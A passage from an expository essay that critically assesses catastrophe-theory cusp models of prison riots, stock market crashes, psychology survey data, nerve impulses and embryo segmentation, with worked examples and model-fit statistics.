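| 2 | 20 | 42 | no |
| 3 | 34 | 38 | no |
| 4 | 28 | 58 | yes |
| 5 | 16 | 46 | no |
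| 6 | 40 | 46 | no |
| 7 | 44 | 66 | yes |
| 8 | 24 | 36 | no |

A cusp with its point at alienation 20 and tension 50 fits all eight weeks. Its edges lie 0.05 × (A − 20)^(3/2) above and below tension 50, where A is alienation, so at A = 44 they are at about 44 and 56. Both disturbed weeks lie above the cusp, where only the disordered state exists. Every quiet week except week 6 lies below the cusp or to its left. Week 6 falls between the edges, where either state is possible, and the model predicts quiet because the prison was quiet the week before.

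The rule that disturbances happen when tension exceeds 50 also fits the data, and it has one adjustable number. The cusp has three, for its position and width, and a fourth if it can tilt. The weights inside the two indices add three more. Eight weeks with two disturbances don't provide enough data to justify so many adjustable numbers, and the cusp's good fit is no reason to prefer it to the simpler rule.

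The cusp can also be made to fit results that never happened. If its point is moved to alienation 0 and its edges are set 0.5 × A^(3/2) above and below 50, all eight weeks fall between the edges, where quiet and disorder are both possible. This cusp is compatible with disturbances in any two of the eight weeks, or 28 possible pairs. Ruling out some of those pairs would require following the prison closely enough between the weekly readings to know that it never crossed an edge. Nobody would publish a curve this wide, but anyone who sets the width by eye after seeing the disturbances is choosing how many outcomes the curve rules out.

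Choosing the index afterwards has a similar effect. If disturbances struck two of the eight weeks at random, they would have a 1 in 28 chance, or about 4 per cent, of falling in the two weeks with the highest tension. A researcher who fixed the index in advance could count such a match as modest evidence, but one who tried ten unrelated indices would have about a 30 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match.

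Sussmann and Zahler went further, arguing, in Rosser's summary, that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so a local estimate can never verify a global shape. Rosser answered that this would rule out confidence tests for every nonlinear statistical model, and that anyone who believes it is objecting to econometrics in general. He is right about the general claim, because statisticians can penalise a model for its adjustable numbers or test it on data they held back, and later researchers developed such methods for the cusp. But the critics had the stronger argument about Gartree, because a single year contains only 52 weeks and one prison has too few major disturbances to determine the edges of a curve.

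In principle, the cusp and the simple threshold make different predictions. Suppose that in the invented prison, after the riot in week 7, alienation stays at 44 and tension drops to 48. The threshold rule predicts calm, while the narrow cusp predicts that disorder will continue until tension falls below about 44. The two also disagree about a week with alienation 10 and tension 60, which the threshold rule classes as an outbreak and the cusp as unrest that grew gradually. A researcher who wrote down the edges beforehand could look for weeks like these and count how often each model was right.

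In *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications*, a sympathetic review for the US Office of Naval Research, Johnson and Lacher (1983) wrote that "practically nothing has been done" on the statistics of detecting catastrophes in data. They recommended funding applied projects only if the proposal named the variables, argued that the model was plausible, and explained which variables the researchers would measure and how. The Gartree study would have met the first and last conditions. The list omitted the requirement that mattered most at Gartree, that researchers fix the curve before anyone looks at the outcomes.

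Zeeman helped review a draft of that report at Warwick. He had continued to work on the subject, and in April 1980 he presented models of endangered institutions, job satisfaction and committee behaviour. His Warwick colleague Ian Stewart admitted in the report that most catastrophe models in the social sciences were qualitative and speculative. Stewart blamed this on the history of the field and thought it was avoidable, since a small but growing number of researchers were running experiments and testing their models against data.

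### Later riots

Wheatley (1981), a former assistant governor at Hull, listed riots at Hull in 1976, Gartree in 1978 and Wormwood Scrubs in 1979. The Gartree riot offered the fairest test of the model because the prison and the kinds of record were the same. The group could have kept the 1972 weights and edges, worked out the two indices for each week up to the riot, and checked whether the prison crossed the edge only in that final week. A crossing then, with few false alarms, would have been strong evidence for the model. A riot well inside the quiet region, or a year of crossings without a riot, would have counted against it. Wheatley complained that there had been "little open critical analysis" of how and why such incidents happen.

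Researchers elsewhere tried to forecast riots from routine records, with poor results. In New York State, David Aziz cut 79 indicators of prison conditions to five: grievances, assaults on staff, assaults on inmates, misbehaviour reports and suicide attempts. In 1978 he tested the system at two maximum-security prisons, Green Haven, which seemed the most prone to crises, and Attica, which seemed the least. Green Haven had 13.4 assaults per 100 staff, against 3.9 at Attica. The indicators could tell the two prisons apart, but *Predicting Major Prison Incidents* reports no evidence that they ever predicted a riot. Aziz already knew which prison was which, so his test was much like fitting a cusp to disturbances that had already happened.

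The Australian study did look for warnings in the weeks before actual events. Victoria's prisons had two major incidents in 1988 and 1989, and changes in the rate of selected minor incidents would not have predicted either. One reason is that the numbers are small. Even a prison of about 500 people had only about ten such incidents a month. If incidents happen independently at that rate, about one month in 20 will have 16 or more by chance. An alarm set at 16 would go off at least once in nearly half of all years, even if nothing in the prison changed. This does not refute the Gartree model, which used different records and a second control variable. But counts of punishments or welfare visits also fluctuate by chance, and a noisy index can cross the edge of a cusp without any real change in tension.

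In *Chaos in Prison*, a later paper, Blackburn-Line of Ohio State University found that researchers still could not explain or predict prison riots, and turned to chaos theory, another branch of mathematics, to explain why the riots seemed random.

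## Stock market crashes

Zeeman applied the cusp to share prices in a 1974 paper, *On the unstable behaviour of stock exchanges*, which Rosser calls the first published use of catastrophe theory in economics. Critics attacked its assumptions about traders, but economists later adopted them. Statisticians worked out how to fit a cusp to data and compare it with simpler curves, which nobody had done for Gartree.

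The model has two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists estimate what a share is worth, buy when it costs less and sell when it costs more. Chartists follow the trend, buying as prices rise and selling as they fall. The state variable, J, is the rate of change of a share index rather than its level, so J is positive in a rising (bull) market and negative in a falling (bear) market. The normal factor, F, is the fundamentalists' excess demand, or what they want to buy minus what they want to sell. The splitting factor, C, is the strength of the chartists. With few chartists, J rises smoothly with F. With many, the market can be either rising or falling at the same F, because chartists reinforce whichever trend exists.

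J has to settle much faster than F and C change. Barunik and Vosvrda (2009), in *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain stock market crashes?*, summarise Zeeman's reasoning that new demand moves prices at once, whereas a change in prices may take weeks or months to alter the fundamentalists' demand because they do research first. This is plausible for fundamentalists, but chartists can react to a fall within the day. If C changes as fast as J, it is a second state variable rather than a control, and the market might go round in cycles, which Thom's list does not cover.

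### A boom and a crash on the surface

The cusp equation x³ − bx − a = 0 can describe a crash, where x is J, a is F, and b is the amount by which speculation exceeds the level at which the surface begins to fold. The numbers are arbitrary.

| Stage | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 | −1 | 0.68 |
| Speculators arrive | 1 | 3 | 1.88 |
| Fundamentalists sell | −1 | 3 | 1.53 |
| End of the boom | −2 | 3 | 1 (about to vanish) |
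| Crash | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Speculators leave | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Fundamentalists buy again | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Steady growth | 1 | −1 | 0.68 |

Rising prices attract speculators, who make prices rise faster. Shares become too expensive and fundamentalists sell, but the boom hardly slows until a reaches −2. Any bad news that lowers demand a little further then removes the upper state, and J drops to −2. Crashes are worse when there are more speculators. J drops by 3 at b = 3 but by only 1.7 at b = 1.

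Zeeman also asked why there is no "upward crash". If speculation stayed at 3, the market would keep falling until a reached 2 and then jump to the upper state. He answered that J in turn affects the controls. A falling market drives speculators away, which closes the pleat. By then shares are cheap, so fundamentalists return, and J climbs through zero without a jump. Confidence grows, speculators come back, and the cycle starts again.

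This explains neatly why markets fall faster than they recover, but it fits the best-known crash, that of 1987, less well. A jump in J puts a bend in the price chart, after which prices fall steadily until the speculators have gone. The table also shows the index still rising when the boom ends. But Rosser notes that in 1987 the US market peaked in August and declined gradually before it plunged on October 19. Most of the loss came on that one day, and the market still closed the year higher than it had begun, according to *Realizing stock market crashes* (Barunik and Kukacka, 2013).

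In 1997 Rosser extended the model to account for the slow decline. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger had found a "period of distress" between the peak and the crash in many historical bubbles, and Rosser represented this period with the butterfly catastrophe. The extension fits the events of 1987 better than the original model, but its two extra control variables make it as hard to refute as the butterfly version of the war model.

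### Traders who follow trends

Zahler and Sussmann attacked the model in *Nature* in 1977, in the only part of their critique that dealt with economics. According to Rosser, they called it "unscientific" because the chartists did not have rational expectations. In economics, traders have rational expectations if they use all the available information and make no systematic forecasting errors. Someone who buys only because prices have been rising does not meet this definition.

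Weintraub (1983), in *Critique and comment. Zeeman's unstable stock exchange*, criticised Zeeman's model but did not object to catastrophe theory in economics as such. According to Rosser, he objected that chartists would need upward-sloping demand curves, meaning that they would want more of a share as its price rose. He cited George Stigler's 1948 argument that no good had ever truly had such a curve. He also rejected the idea that a trader might forecast tomorrow's price from past prices, writing: "There is no evidence whatsoever to support such an hypothesis". He relied on the random walk model, in which past price changes do not help predict future ones.

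Rosser replies to Weintraub that a chartist's whole demand curve shifts when prices rise. Suppose a chartist wants 10 shares at a price of 100. When the price rises to 105, she expects 110 and wants 15 shares, though she would want 17 if she could still buy them at 100. Her curve slopes downward at every moment, yet she buys more after a rise. Rosser concedes that the surface is then not an equilibrium in the economist's usual sense, because it describes a steady pattern of shifting demand. A computer program that sells whenever prices fall trades on past prices, which is a counterexample to Weintraub's claim about evidence. Computer trading is one of the most discussed possible causes of the 1987 crash.

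Rosser answers Zahler and Sussmann by pointing to what economists did next. In 1977 most financial economists assumed that traders were rational and alike. Fischer Black suggested in his 1986 presidential address to the American Finance Association that "noise traders" might exist, and the idea became more respectable when the Dow Jones average fell 22 per cent on October 19, 1987. Models with several kinds of trader then became common. For example, Chiarella, Dieci and Gardini (2002) list Zeeman's model among the antecedents of the basic fundamentalist and chartist model they use.

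Kortian's *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey for the Reserve Bank of Australia, independently supports this history. It attributes renewed academic interest in asset prices partly to exceptional market events and devotes a section to noise traders. It also covers models of the crash in which traders have different information, so irrational traders are only one of the available explanations.

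The critics were wrong to treat rational expectations, the leading economic theory of the day, as a condition for being scientific, and economists soon relaxed it. But the success of models with two types of trader supports Zeeman's assumption about traders, not his use of the cusp. Rosser acknowledges that few of these models use catastrophe theory explicitly, and he thinks that the need for a potential is a serious problem for many economic applications. Zeeman had also not measured his control variables. In 1976 he admitted that one of them, the splitting factor, was hard to identify, and suggested that it might be related to the amount of stock held by speculators compared with long-term investors.

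### A cusp with random noise

Critics had also complained that there was no statistical method for testing catastrophe models. Loren Cobb and his colleagues supplied one for the cusp from about 1980. In Cobb's version the state still slides downhill, but it also receives a random push at every instant:

dx = (a + bx − x³) dt + σ dW,

where dW is the push and σ sets its strength. If a and b stay fixed for long enough, the share of time that the system spends near each x settles into a fixed probability density, f. At that point the downhill drift exactly balances the random spreading, so (a + bx − x³) f = (σ²/2) f′. Dividing by f and integrating gives the logarithm of f, and in units where σ² = 2 the result is

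f(x) ∝ exp(ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4).

The exponent is minus the potential, so each valley of the potential becomes a peak of the density. At b = 3 and a = 0, the density has equal peaks at ±1.73, each about 9.5 times as high as the dip between them. At a = 1, the upper peak is about 31 times as high as the lower one.

Cobb's density does not depend on the system's past states. At a = 1 it puts the system in the deep valley almost all the time, even if the system came up from below. The formula assumes that the controls stay fixed while noise carries the system back and forth over the ridge many times. In Zeeman's account, by contrast, the market stays in its boom until the upper state vanishes. A good fit to Cobb's density is therefore evidence for two modes but cannot be evidence for hysteresis.

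To fit the formula, an analyst writes a and b as weighted sums of measured indicators and x as a rescaled version of the measured outcome. With two indicators, this makes eight adjustable numbers. A computer then finds the values that make the observed data most probable. The analyst also fits at least two other models to the same data, a straight-line regression and a logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−a/b²)). The logistic curve is harder to beat because it can rise as steeply as the data require without folding over. The models are usually compared by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each adjustable number, so lower is better.

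R², the share of variation explained, is less reliable for a cusp model because the model can make two predictions at once. Under the "delay convention", the analyst compares each observation with the predicted peak on the same side of the dip between the two. If the model predicts 1.73 or −1.73, an observation near either value counts as a good fit.

Rosser describes an early economic use of Cobb's method, in which Fischer and Jammernegg (1986) fitted a cusp to US data from June 1957 to June 1983. They placed the cusp point where unemployment and expected inflation were both about 7 per cent. In their account, inflation jumped to the upper sheet in 1973–74, fell back, and jumped again at the end of 1977. After 1980 it fell gradually by going around the cusp point. Cusp fitting became much easier after *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R* (Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers 2009) presented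 free software that implements and extends Cobb's method. Grasman (2024) maintains the package, *cusp*, which also fits the rival linear and logistic models.

### The crashes of 1987 and 2001

Barunik and Vosvrda were, by their own account, the first to fit a stochastic cusp to stock market data. They used daily returns (percentage changes) of the S&P 500 index in 1987–1988 and 2001–2002. For the normal factor, they took the trading volume in shares that rose, divided by the volume in shares that fell. For the splitting factor, they took the put/call ratio, which compares trading in options that pay off when prices fall with trading in options that pay off when prices rise. They expected the 1987 crash to have come from within the market and the 2001 one from outside, through the attacks of September 11. A cusp should then win only for 1987, and it did:

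| BIC (lower is better) | 1987–1988 | 2001–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1350 | 1547 |
| Logistic curve | 850 | 519 |
| Cusp, each indicator on its expected axis | 663 | 672 |
| Cusp, both indicators on both axes | 661 | 649 |

A separate test put the probability of at least one bifurcation point at 75 per cent in the first period and 26 per cent in the second. Barunik and Vosvrda themselves called these results "not so statistically strong".

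This was a real test, since the logistic curve could have won both times, but the second state in the 1987 data is a bump around a single day. The simplest cusp that Barunik and Vosvrda fitted uses no indicators, with a = 1.60 and b = 3.79. With their rescaling, one peak lies at a daily return near zero and the other at a fall of about 16 per cent. The lower peak is about 1/490 as high as the upper one and, allowing for its greater width, implies a fall of that order once in every 300 or 400 trading days. In the sample of about 400 days, the only fall of that order was the 20.5 per cent drop on October 19, 1987. The next-largest was 8.3 per cent. A model that can fit such a bump will easily beat one that cannot. Refitting the models without October 19 would show whether anything else in those two years favours a cusp. The 2001–2002 data contain no such day, as the largest daily fall was 4.9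 per cent.

The indicators are also doubtful. The ratio of rising to falling volume comes from the same day as the return, and it is bound to be high on days when the market went up, much as bared teeth counted both as rage and as snarling in the dog model. This ratio also contributed most to the fit. Removing it from the larger 1987 model, which had five indicators, lowered the log-likelihood from −283 to −488, while removing any other indicator changed it by at most 13. The put/call ratio measures which way option traders are betting, whereas Zeeman's splitting factor is the amount of speculation. If trading in both kinds of option doubled, there would be far more speculation but the ratio would stay the same.

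The fit also does not depend on the order of the days. Shuffling them, while keeping each return with its own indicators, would leave every number in the table unchanged. Zeeman's account, however, requires a particular order, with a long boom on one sheet followed by a fall to the other.

### Twenty-seven years of returns

Cobb's method requires noise of constant strength, but markets have calm and turbulent periods. Barunik and Kukacka therefore estimated each day's volatility from price changes at five-minute intervals and divided the day's return by it before fitting the cusp. They first tested the method on simulated data with a known cusp. When the noise was constant, 100 runs gave estimates of −2.06, 3.08, −1.02 and 4.00 for coefficients whose true values were −2, 3, −1 and 4. When the volatility varied and they did not correct for it, the estimate for the third coefficient was −7.09,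 and in the run they illustrate, the two peaks blurred into one.

Barunik and Kukacka then fitted S&P 500 returns from February 1984 to November 2010. On the corrected returns, the best cusp model had a BIC of 9,534, against 11,851 for the logistic curve and 15,313 for the straight line (lower is better). On the raw returns, the logistic curve fit better than the cusps, with a BIC of 11,359 against 15,546 or worse. They concluded that, over the long period, a cusp describes the stock market better than the alternatives.

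Their coefficients do not support a market with two states, however. A cusp has two peaks only if b is positive. In the winning model, b is −1.33, minus 0.05 times the put/call ratio, plus 0.30 times the change in trading volume. Only an extraordinary surge in volume could bring b above zero, so the fitted market is in the smooth region on almost every day. The cusp must have fit better than the logistic curve for some other reason, perhaps the shape of its single peak. The winning model also has a higher log-likelihood (−4,733) than a larger model (−4,786) that differs only in leaving free two weights the winning model fixes at zero. That cannot happen if the computer has found the best fit for both, because the larger model includes the restricted one as a special case.

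The half-year samples around individual crashes are more favourable to Zeeman. For 1987 the cusp fit better than the logistic curve, with a BIC of 220 against 252, and the constant part of b was 0.32, so two states were at least possible. For 2008 the larger cusp and the logistic curve both had a BIC of about 224, while the restricted cusp had 246 and the constant part of its b was again well below zero. Barunik and Kukacka suggest that the falls of 2008 came from the housing market rather than from share traders.

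They also moved a half-year window through the whole period, one month at a time. The cusp fitted better than the logistic curve until about 2003, had no advantage from then until about 2009, and then regained a little of it. The put/call ratio had a significant effect on b until 1996 and rarely afterwards. For most windows, a test could not reject the hypothesis that the returns had a single peak, even at the 10% significance level. A result that depends this much on the period is weak support for a general model of crashes, although it shows that researchers could now run tests that Zeeman's idea could fail.

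### Cusp fitting in psychology

Psychologists and education researchers use the same software, and were still publishing cusp fits in 2025. *The detrimental effects of student-disordered behavior at school*, a typical example, uses pupils' engagement with reading as the state variable, their enjoyment of reading as the normal factor, and classroom disorder as the splitting factor. The cusp had a lower BIC (7,029) than the logistic curve (11,593) or the straight line (11,704), and both factors had significant effects.

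The market data show that outperforming rival models should not be enough to accept a cusp model. *The effect of school size and class size on school preparedness* lists stricter conditions: both factors should matter, the cusp should beat its linear and nonlinear competitors, about 10 per cent of the cases should fall in the region with two states, and the outcome should have two peaks there. The 27-year market model would fail the third condition.

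Even the full list leaves out hysteresis and jumps. A survey that questions each pupil once can't record anyone changing, so two peaks may only mean two kinds of pupil, as with the bold and timid dogs. Questionnaires can also create peaks at the ends of their scales. In the 2025 study *Aberrant Responding in Hypothesis Testing*, for example, the splitting factor is careless answering and the state variable is how safe students feel at school. Above a certain level of carelessness, feelings of safety are supposed to switch between low and high. But a student who ticks the same box all the way down the page will report feeling very safe or very unsafe without feeling either.

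*The Dual Role of Digital Self-Efficacy in Reading Engagement*, which uses the method, mentions that people occasionally question whether the model applies. Cernevicius (2022) reviewed published applications in *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences*, a student thesis at the University of Groningen, and called the approach "a difficult, niche case" because the methods are limited and the models are hard to use. The peaks in Cobb's density also depend on the scale of the outcome, as those in the war polls did. Following the same pupils through a school year would avoid most of these problems. If a class became disorderly, a cusp with hysteresis would imply that some pupils who had stopped reading stayed disengaged even after disorder fell back to the level at which they used to read.

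## Nerve impulses and embryo segments

In biology, Zeeman modelled processes that laboratories could record. In 1972 he published equations for the heartbeat and the nerve impulse, and in 1976 he and the embryologist Jonathan Cooke proposed a model of how a vertebrate embryo divides its back into the blocks that later form its vertebrae. The nerve equations fared worse than a theory that physiologists had built from measured currents. The embryo model required an oscillator that nobody had seen until biologists found one in 1997.

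### A sudden start and a slow return

A nerve cell keeps a steady voltage across its membrane until a strong enough stimulus makes it fire. The voltage then shoots up within about a millisecond and falls back more gradually over the next few. Heart cells also fire abruptly, but they stay excited far longer, so their voltage trace looks more like a rectangle. Zeeman suggested that the two shapes came from different catastrophes.

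Both of his models use the cusp equation x³ − bx − a = 0, in which x settles quickly while the controls change slowly. In the heart model, b stays at 1 and a changes at the rate x₀ − x, where x₀ is the resting value of x. In Open Source Physics' *Zeeman Heartbeat Model*, x is the length of a muscle fibre and the slow variable is electrochemical activity. If x₀ is 0.8, a rests at −0.29. When a pacemaker pushes a below −0.385, the relaxed state disappears and the fibre snaps to x = −1.15. Because x is now less than 0.8, a rises. When a reaches 0.385, the fibre snaps back to x = 1.15 and then gradually returns to rest.

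For the nerve, Zeeman let b move as well. In the same letters, a changes at the rate 1 − b and b at the rate 2(x − b). The nerve rests at x = 1, and −x plays the part of the voltage. These are approximate values after a stimulus that lowers a, if x settles at once:

| Stage | b | a | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stimulus | 1 | −0.385 | 0.58 (about to vanish) |
| Spike | 1 | −0.385 | −1.15 |
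| Early recovery | 0.35 | −0.31 | −0.85 |
| Late recovery | 0 | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Rounding the cusp point | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly recovered | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The nerve fires when its state falls off the edge of the upper sheet, but it recovers smoothly. By the time a returns to zero, b is negative and the pleat has closed, so the state moves around the back of the pleat from the lower sheet to the upper one, as a liquid can turn to vapour without boiling.

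Whether the nerve takes the detour depends on the stimulus. If a stimulus pushes x below zero and leaves a and b at their resting values, x settles at −1. The path then meets the edge of the pleat when b has fallen only to about 0.36, and x jumps back by about 1. Suckley and Biktashev (2003), in *Comparison of Asymptotics of Heart and Nerve Excitability*, also found that a small change in the starting point can turn the smooth return into a jump. This counts against the model, because a real nerve impulse has much the same shape whatever triggered it.

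### Measured currents

The British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had published their own equations twenty years earlier, in 1952, based on their work on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. According to Clay, a physiologist who reviewed later revisions of their model, the work began with the voltage clamp, a technique that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter records the current. By repeating this at many voltages, they found how the flows of sodium and potassium depend on voltage and time.

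They then put the flows together. With the voltage E in millivolts above rest, and time in milliseconds, E changes at the rate

36n⁴(−12 − E) + 120m³h(115 − E) + 0.3(10.6 − E).

The three terms are the potassium, sodium and leak currents. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the membrane's channels have opened. Each has its own equation, which Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to the clamp data. They then tested the model on the speed of an impulse along the fibre, which they had not fitted. According to WhyDoMath's *More About the Math*, the predicted speed was within about 11 per cent of the measured speed of 21.2 metres per second.

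Zeeman's model has no comparable derivation, but his claim that a nerve recovers slowly because its path goes around a cusp point can be checked against these equations. Sussmann and Zahler attacked his biological models along with the social ones, and Poston pointed readers to letters in *Nature* that listed errors and misquotations in their article there. Yet nobody published a direct test of the claim for thirty years, according to Suckley and Biktashev, who then carried one out.

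They worked out how quickly each variable responds during an impulse and found that E and m were always faster than n and h. Two slow variables are enough for a cusp, so Zeeman's idea was at least possible. To bring out the shape of the underlying surface, they made E and m a thousand times faster. The impulse still began suddenly, but the return, which had been smooth, now included a jump.

The geometry explains part of this. At the standard values the surface has two separate folds and no cusp point. The folds could meet only at a voltage of about 31.9, where the equations would require n⁴ to be −0.021, and a fourth power can't be negative. Suckley and Biktashev then altered the 10.6 in the leak term. They could reasonably do so because Hodgkin and Huxley had not measured it but had chosen it to make the resting voltage zero. Raising it to 25 joins the folds and creates a cusp point, but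 the impulse still jumped back, and no reasonable change of the constants made it return smoothly around the cusp. In a companion paper, *The Asymptotic Structure of the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations*, Suckley and Biktashev concluded that capturing the slow return would need a different mathematical approach.

This check used equations rather than recordings from a nerve, but the equations reproduce the recordings well enough for the result to matter. Zeeman's heart model did a little better. The equations that Denis Noble adapted for heart cells in 1962 have only one slow variable, as Zeeman had supposed. But in these equations, too, the return is slower than the onset, whereas Zeeman's heart jumps back. Zeeman's heart equations also closely resemble a pair that Richard FitzHugh published in 1961. FitzHugh had added terms to an older oscillator, Balthasar van der Pol's, so that it behaved like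 Hodgkin and Huxley's nerve model. Researchers still use FitzHugh's equations and their variants to simulate large numbers of cells, so the useful part of the heart model did not depend on catastrophe theory.

### A clock and a front

The blocks of tissue in the embryo model are *somites*, which form in pairs beside the future spinal cord, one pair after another from head to tail, and later give rise to vertebrae, muscle and skin. Embryos of one species make nearly the same number of somites even when they differ in size. In *A clock and wavefront model*, Cooke and Zeeman (1976) tried to explain this constancy, which they said most models of the time could not. Conrad Waddington, the embryologist who pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down branching valleys, had made amphibian embryos of different sizes with Elizabeth Deuchar. They found that the bigger embryos had bigger somites.

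*Waves, patterns and bifurcations* (2024), a tutorial review of the field, describes problems with two other explanations. In Alan Turing's theory of biological patterns, chemicals that react and diffuse set a fixed spacing, so a larger embryo should get more somites rather than larger ones. If each boundary instead formed where some chemical reached a particular concentration, a snake with more than 200 vertebrae would need an implausible number of separate thresholds.

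In Cooke and Zeeman's model, every cell has a timer, which runs out later the nearer the cell is to the tail. Cells therefore change from unsegmented to somite tissue in order, and the boundary between the two, the *wavefront*, moves down the body without the cells needing to signal to one another. Each cell also contains a clock, an oscillator synchronized with those in the other cells, which lets the cell change only at one point in its cycle. Between those points, the wavefront passes over a strip of cells that are due to change. When the clocks next reach that point, the whole strip changes at once and becomes a somite.

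The length of a somite is therefore the speed of the front multiplied by the period of the clock. The number of somites depends only on how many times the clock ticks before the front reaches the tail. Suppose a front covers 6 millimetres in 75 hours, or 80 micrometres an hour. If the clock ticks every 90 minutes, each somite is 120 micrometres long and the embryo has 50 of them. In an embryo half as long, the front still takes 75 hours to reach the tail, so it moves at half the speed and the embryo has 50 somites of 60 micrometres. A clock that ticked half as often would give 25 somites, each twice as long.

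The paper has no explicit equations. Cooke and Zeeman drew a cusp surface with time and position as its controls, and *Waves, patterns and bifurcations* supplies a potential to match:

F = z⁴/4 − pz²/2 + μtz.

Here z is the state of a cell, which is positive before the change and negative after it. The cell's position is p, which increases towards the tail, t is time and μ is a constant. This is the cusp from the earlier worked example with b = p and a = −μt. Without a clock, a cell at p = 1 changes when μt reaches 0.385, and one at p = 3 changes when μt reaches 2.

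The review represents the clock as a regular downward push on z, which carries a cell over the ridge if the ridge is near enough. If each push is 1.2 and the ticks come at μt = 1, 2 and 3, the front advances like this:

| Tick (μt) | Changed cells extend to | Front without the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 3.0 | p = 1.9 |
| 2 | p = 4.1 | p = 3.0 |
| 3 | p = 5.0 | p = 3.9 |

Each tick makes a block of cells change early. The blocks also shrink, from 1.1 to 0.9 units of p, which could help explain why somites sometimes get smaller as development goes on. If the push is too weak or the clock too slow, some cells reach the edge of the pleat between ticks and change one by one.

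### The oscillating gene

The first evidence came from experiments in which several groups briefly warmed frog embryos. A few normal somites formed before the first defective one, which suggested that the cells were committed well before any boundary was visible. When Claudio Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment on chicks, the defects recurred every six or seven somites in about 15 per cent of embryos. Forming that many somites takes roughly as long as one cycle of cell division, and Stern's group proposed a model in which cell division sets the rhythm and there is no wavefront. For some years the evidence favoured neither model.

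In 1997 Isabelle Palmeirim, Olivier Pourquié and colleagues found that *c-hairy1*, a chick relative of a gene that helps to divide fruit flies into segments, was active in different parts of the unsegmented tissue in different embryos. To test whether these were stages of a moving pattern, they cut embryos in two, preserved one side at once and kept the other alive for a while. When the delay was 90 minutes, both sides showed the same pattern, but the second had one more somite. A chick takes 90 minutes to make a somite, so the gene went through one cycle per somite. A cycle of a different length would have counted against the model. Biologists later found similar oscillations in zebrafish, mice and human cells, with periods of about 30 minutes, 2 hours and 5 hours.

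The original model was partly wrong. McDaniel, Simsek and colleagues (2024), in *Spatiotemporal control of pattern formation during somitogenesis*, separate the 1976 version from the one that most biologists adopted after 1997. In the 1976 model the clock ticks everywhere at once, but the activity of *c-hairy1* sweeps from tail to head in waves. Cooke himself distinguished the two versions in 1998, writing that in the original the clock and the wavefront were "merely passing like ships in the night". In the later version the front slows and finally freezes the clock, leaving a stripe of gene activity in the tissue.

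The explanation of the front also changed. Cooke had preferred a timer to a chemical signal, but in 2001 two laboratories reported that a protein signal called FGF is strongest at the tail and weakens towards the head. More FGF gave smaller somites and less gave larger ones. In the later version, the front is the place where FGF drops below a threshold, and it retreats as the tail grows. A 2024 review, *Species-specific roles of the Notch ligands, receptors, and targets*, attributes this later idea of a front made by a signalling gradient to the 1976 paper.

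McDaniel and colleagues argue that the threshold is wrong too. Their laboratory measured the activity of ERK, an enzyme that FGF switches on, in zebrafish. The ERK level at which boundaries were determined changed from stage to stage, but the ratio of the gradient's slope to its level stayed the same. When they removed the tail bud from pieces of tissue, ERK activity fell and the somites were smaller, as expected if the ratio sets the boundaries. A threshold should have produced larger ones.

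The same laboratory also bathed zebrafish mutants with no working clock in drugs that reduce ERK activity, at regular intervals, and segments formed again. This is strong evidence that a rhythm makes the segments, because the experimenters supplied the rhythm themselves and saw its effect. The result also partly restores the 1976 model, in which the clock makes a smoothly moving front advance in steps, although the clock now acts through the chemical gradient and not independently of it.

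McDaniel and colleagues still call the original model the textbook one, and other work from 2024 builds on it. *The Clock and Wavefront Self-Organizing model recreates the dynamics of mouse somitogenesis* reports that researchers debate how cells keep their oscillations coordinated across the tissue. A study of the first chick somites, *Spatio-temporal dynamics of early somite segmentation in the chicken embryo*, found boundaries regular enough to suggest a clock and wavefront, but no regular period in the gene's activity. Biologists have therefore confirmed the general mechanism, at least for most somites, but still disagree about its parts.

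### What the cusp contributed

Zeeman reprinted the embryo paper in his 1977 collection on catastrophe theory. *Waves, patterns and bifurcations* gives the theory too much credit in saying that it predicted the oscillator 21 years before the proof. The oscillator is a cycle, and Thom's list covers only jumps between resting states. The idea of a biological clock wasn't new either. Brian Goodwin and Morrel Cohen had proposed in 1969 that two clocks running at different speeds could lay out patterns in an embryo, including somites. Their model had waves, which Cooke and Zeeman's lacked. By 1982 Hans Meinhardt, whose models were based on reacting and diffusing chemicals, had arrived at an oscillator for somites without using a cusp.

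The rule that somite length equals speed times period does not need a cusp either. According to the same review, it holds for any front and any clock, because no other combination of a speed and a period gives a length. Using time as a control variable also takes the model outside Thom's theorem. A defender could treat time as a stand-in for some substance that builds up slowly in the cell, but then the case for a cusp depends on that substance, which the model does not identify.

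Cooke and Zeeman did take from the theory the idea of the front as a sudden and possibly hidden change of state. Thom had already described the development of form as a series of jumps between stable states. In a 1974 paper Zeeman distinguished a *primary* wave, in which cells switch from one course of development to another, from a *secondary* wave that follows after a delay and makes the change visible. In an epidemic, similarly, infection spreads first and symptoms follow. The heat experiments fit this picture, and so do those with FGF, which could not alter the size of the next four or five somites due to form in chicks and zebrafish because the cells were already committed. It was useful to look for this pattern, though any process with a delay between a change and its visible effects would show it.

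The two models fared differently mainly because experimenters had to look for different things to test them. The nerve model relied on the cusp as its explanation, and Suckley and Biktashev did not find one in the equations based on measurements. In the embryo, biologists could look for a clock, measure its period and alter the front without asking whether the cells sat on a folded surface. If they do, *Waves, patterns and bifurcations* points out, an outside push should turn any cell in the two-state region into somite tissue without help from the clock. In a related experiment, biologists took embryonic tissue that does not normally form somites and treated it with Noggin, a protein that blocks another signal. The tissue formed somite-like balls almost simultaneously, with no clock, but the balls lay in a heap instead of a row, and their cells lacked the ordered front and back halves of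 a real somite. This result is only a hint, because the experiment did not show whether the cells had two stable states.

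## The backlash and what survived it

Cooke and Zeeman published their embryo model in 1976, just as other mathematicians began to attack catastrophe theory in public. The dispute lasted about two years, in technical papers and in the news and letters pages of *Science* and *Nature*. According to Rosser, it left doubts that gradually eroded support for using the theory at all.

### Publicity and attack

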